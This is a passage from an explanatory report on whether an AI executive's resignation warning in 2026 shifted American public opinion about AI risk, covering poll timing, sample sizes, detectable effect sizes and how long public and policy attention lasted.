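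Even polls that asked the same question would need careful timing. If the first was taken in the spring, any change would include the effects of the July break-ins. If the second was taken a week after the post, it would also reflect that week's other events, including other warnings from AI companies. The best design would be to interview the same people shortly before and after the post, and to ask in the second interview whether they had heard of the resignation. Nobody knew that the post was coming, so a pollster could have had the earlier interviews only by luck, for example from a weekly survey that already included the question.

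No published survey seems to have measured how the resignation affected public opinion. The Existential Risk Observatory came closest to having a baseline, since it asked its unprompted question in August, but its next wave would have to use the same wording and would again include only about 300 people. With samples that small, awareness would have to change by about eight points to be distinguishable from chance. YouGov has asked its concern question for longer, but its published readings before and after the post are too far apart to isolate a change in one week.

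A real effect could also be too small for a poll to detect. Suppose that one American adult in five heard about Coxon's warning, and that it changed the answers of one in ten of those who did. That would be more than five million people, but the national figure would move by only two points. Two polls of POLITICO's size, each with a margin of error of 2.2 points, could reliably detect only a difference of about 3.1 points or more.

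### Whether attention lasted

A month later, Ortutay and Sanders wrote that the danger of AI escaping human control was "emerging as a more pressing concern," though they had not measured this trend. The people they interviewed had other worries too. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, named job losses as his first concern and could picture driverless trucks on Interstate 35 day and night. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated that the president would let AI companies "do whatever they want." By the November election, few voters named AI as the main reason for their vote.

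Attention lasted longer among the people who build and regulate AI. On November 30, twelve weeks after the resignation, Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI were still publishing proposals to limit AI development, and observers expected the new Congress to take up a bill on testing the most powerful models. It is less clear how long the public kept thinking about extinction. Weekly counts of news stories or internet searches would help, but the large studies of news coverage all end in 2024, and no one seems to have published a similar study for the autumn of 2026.
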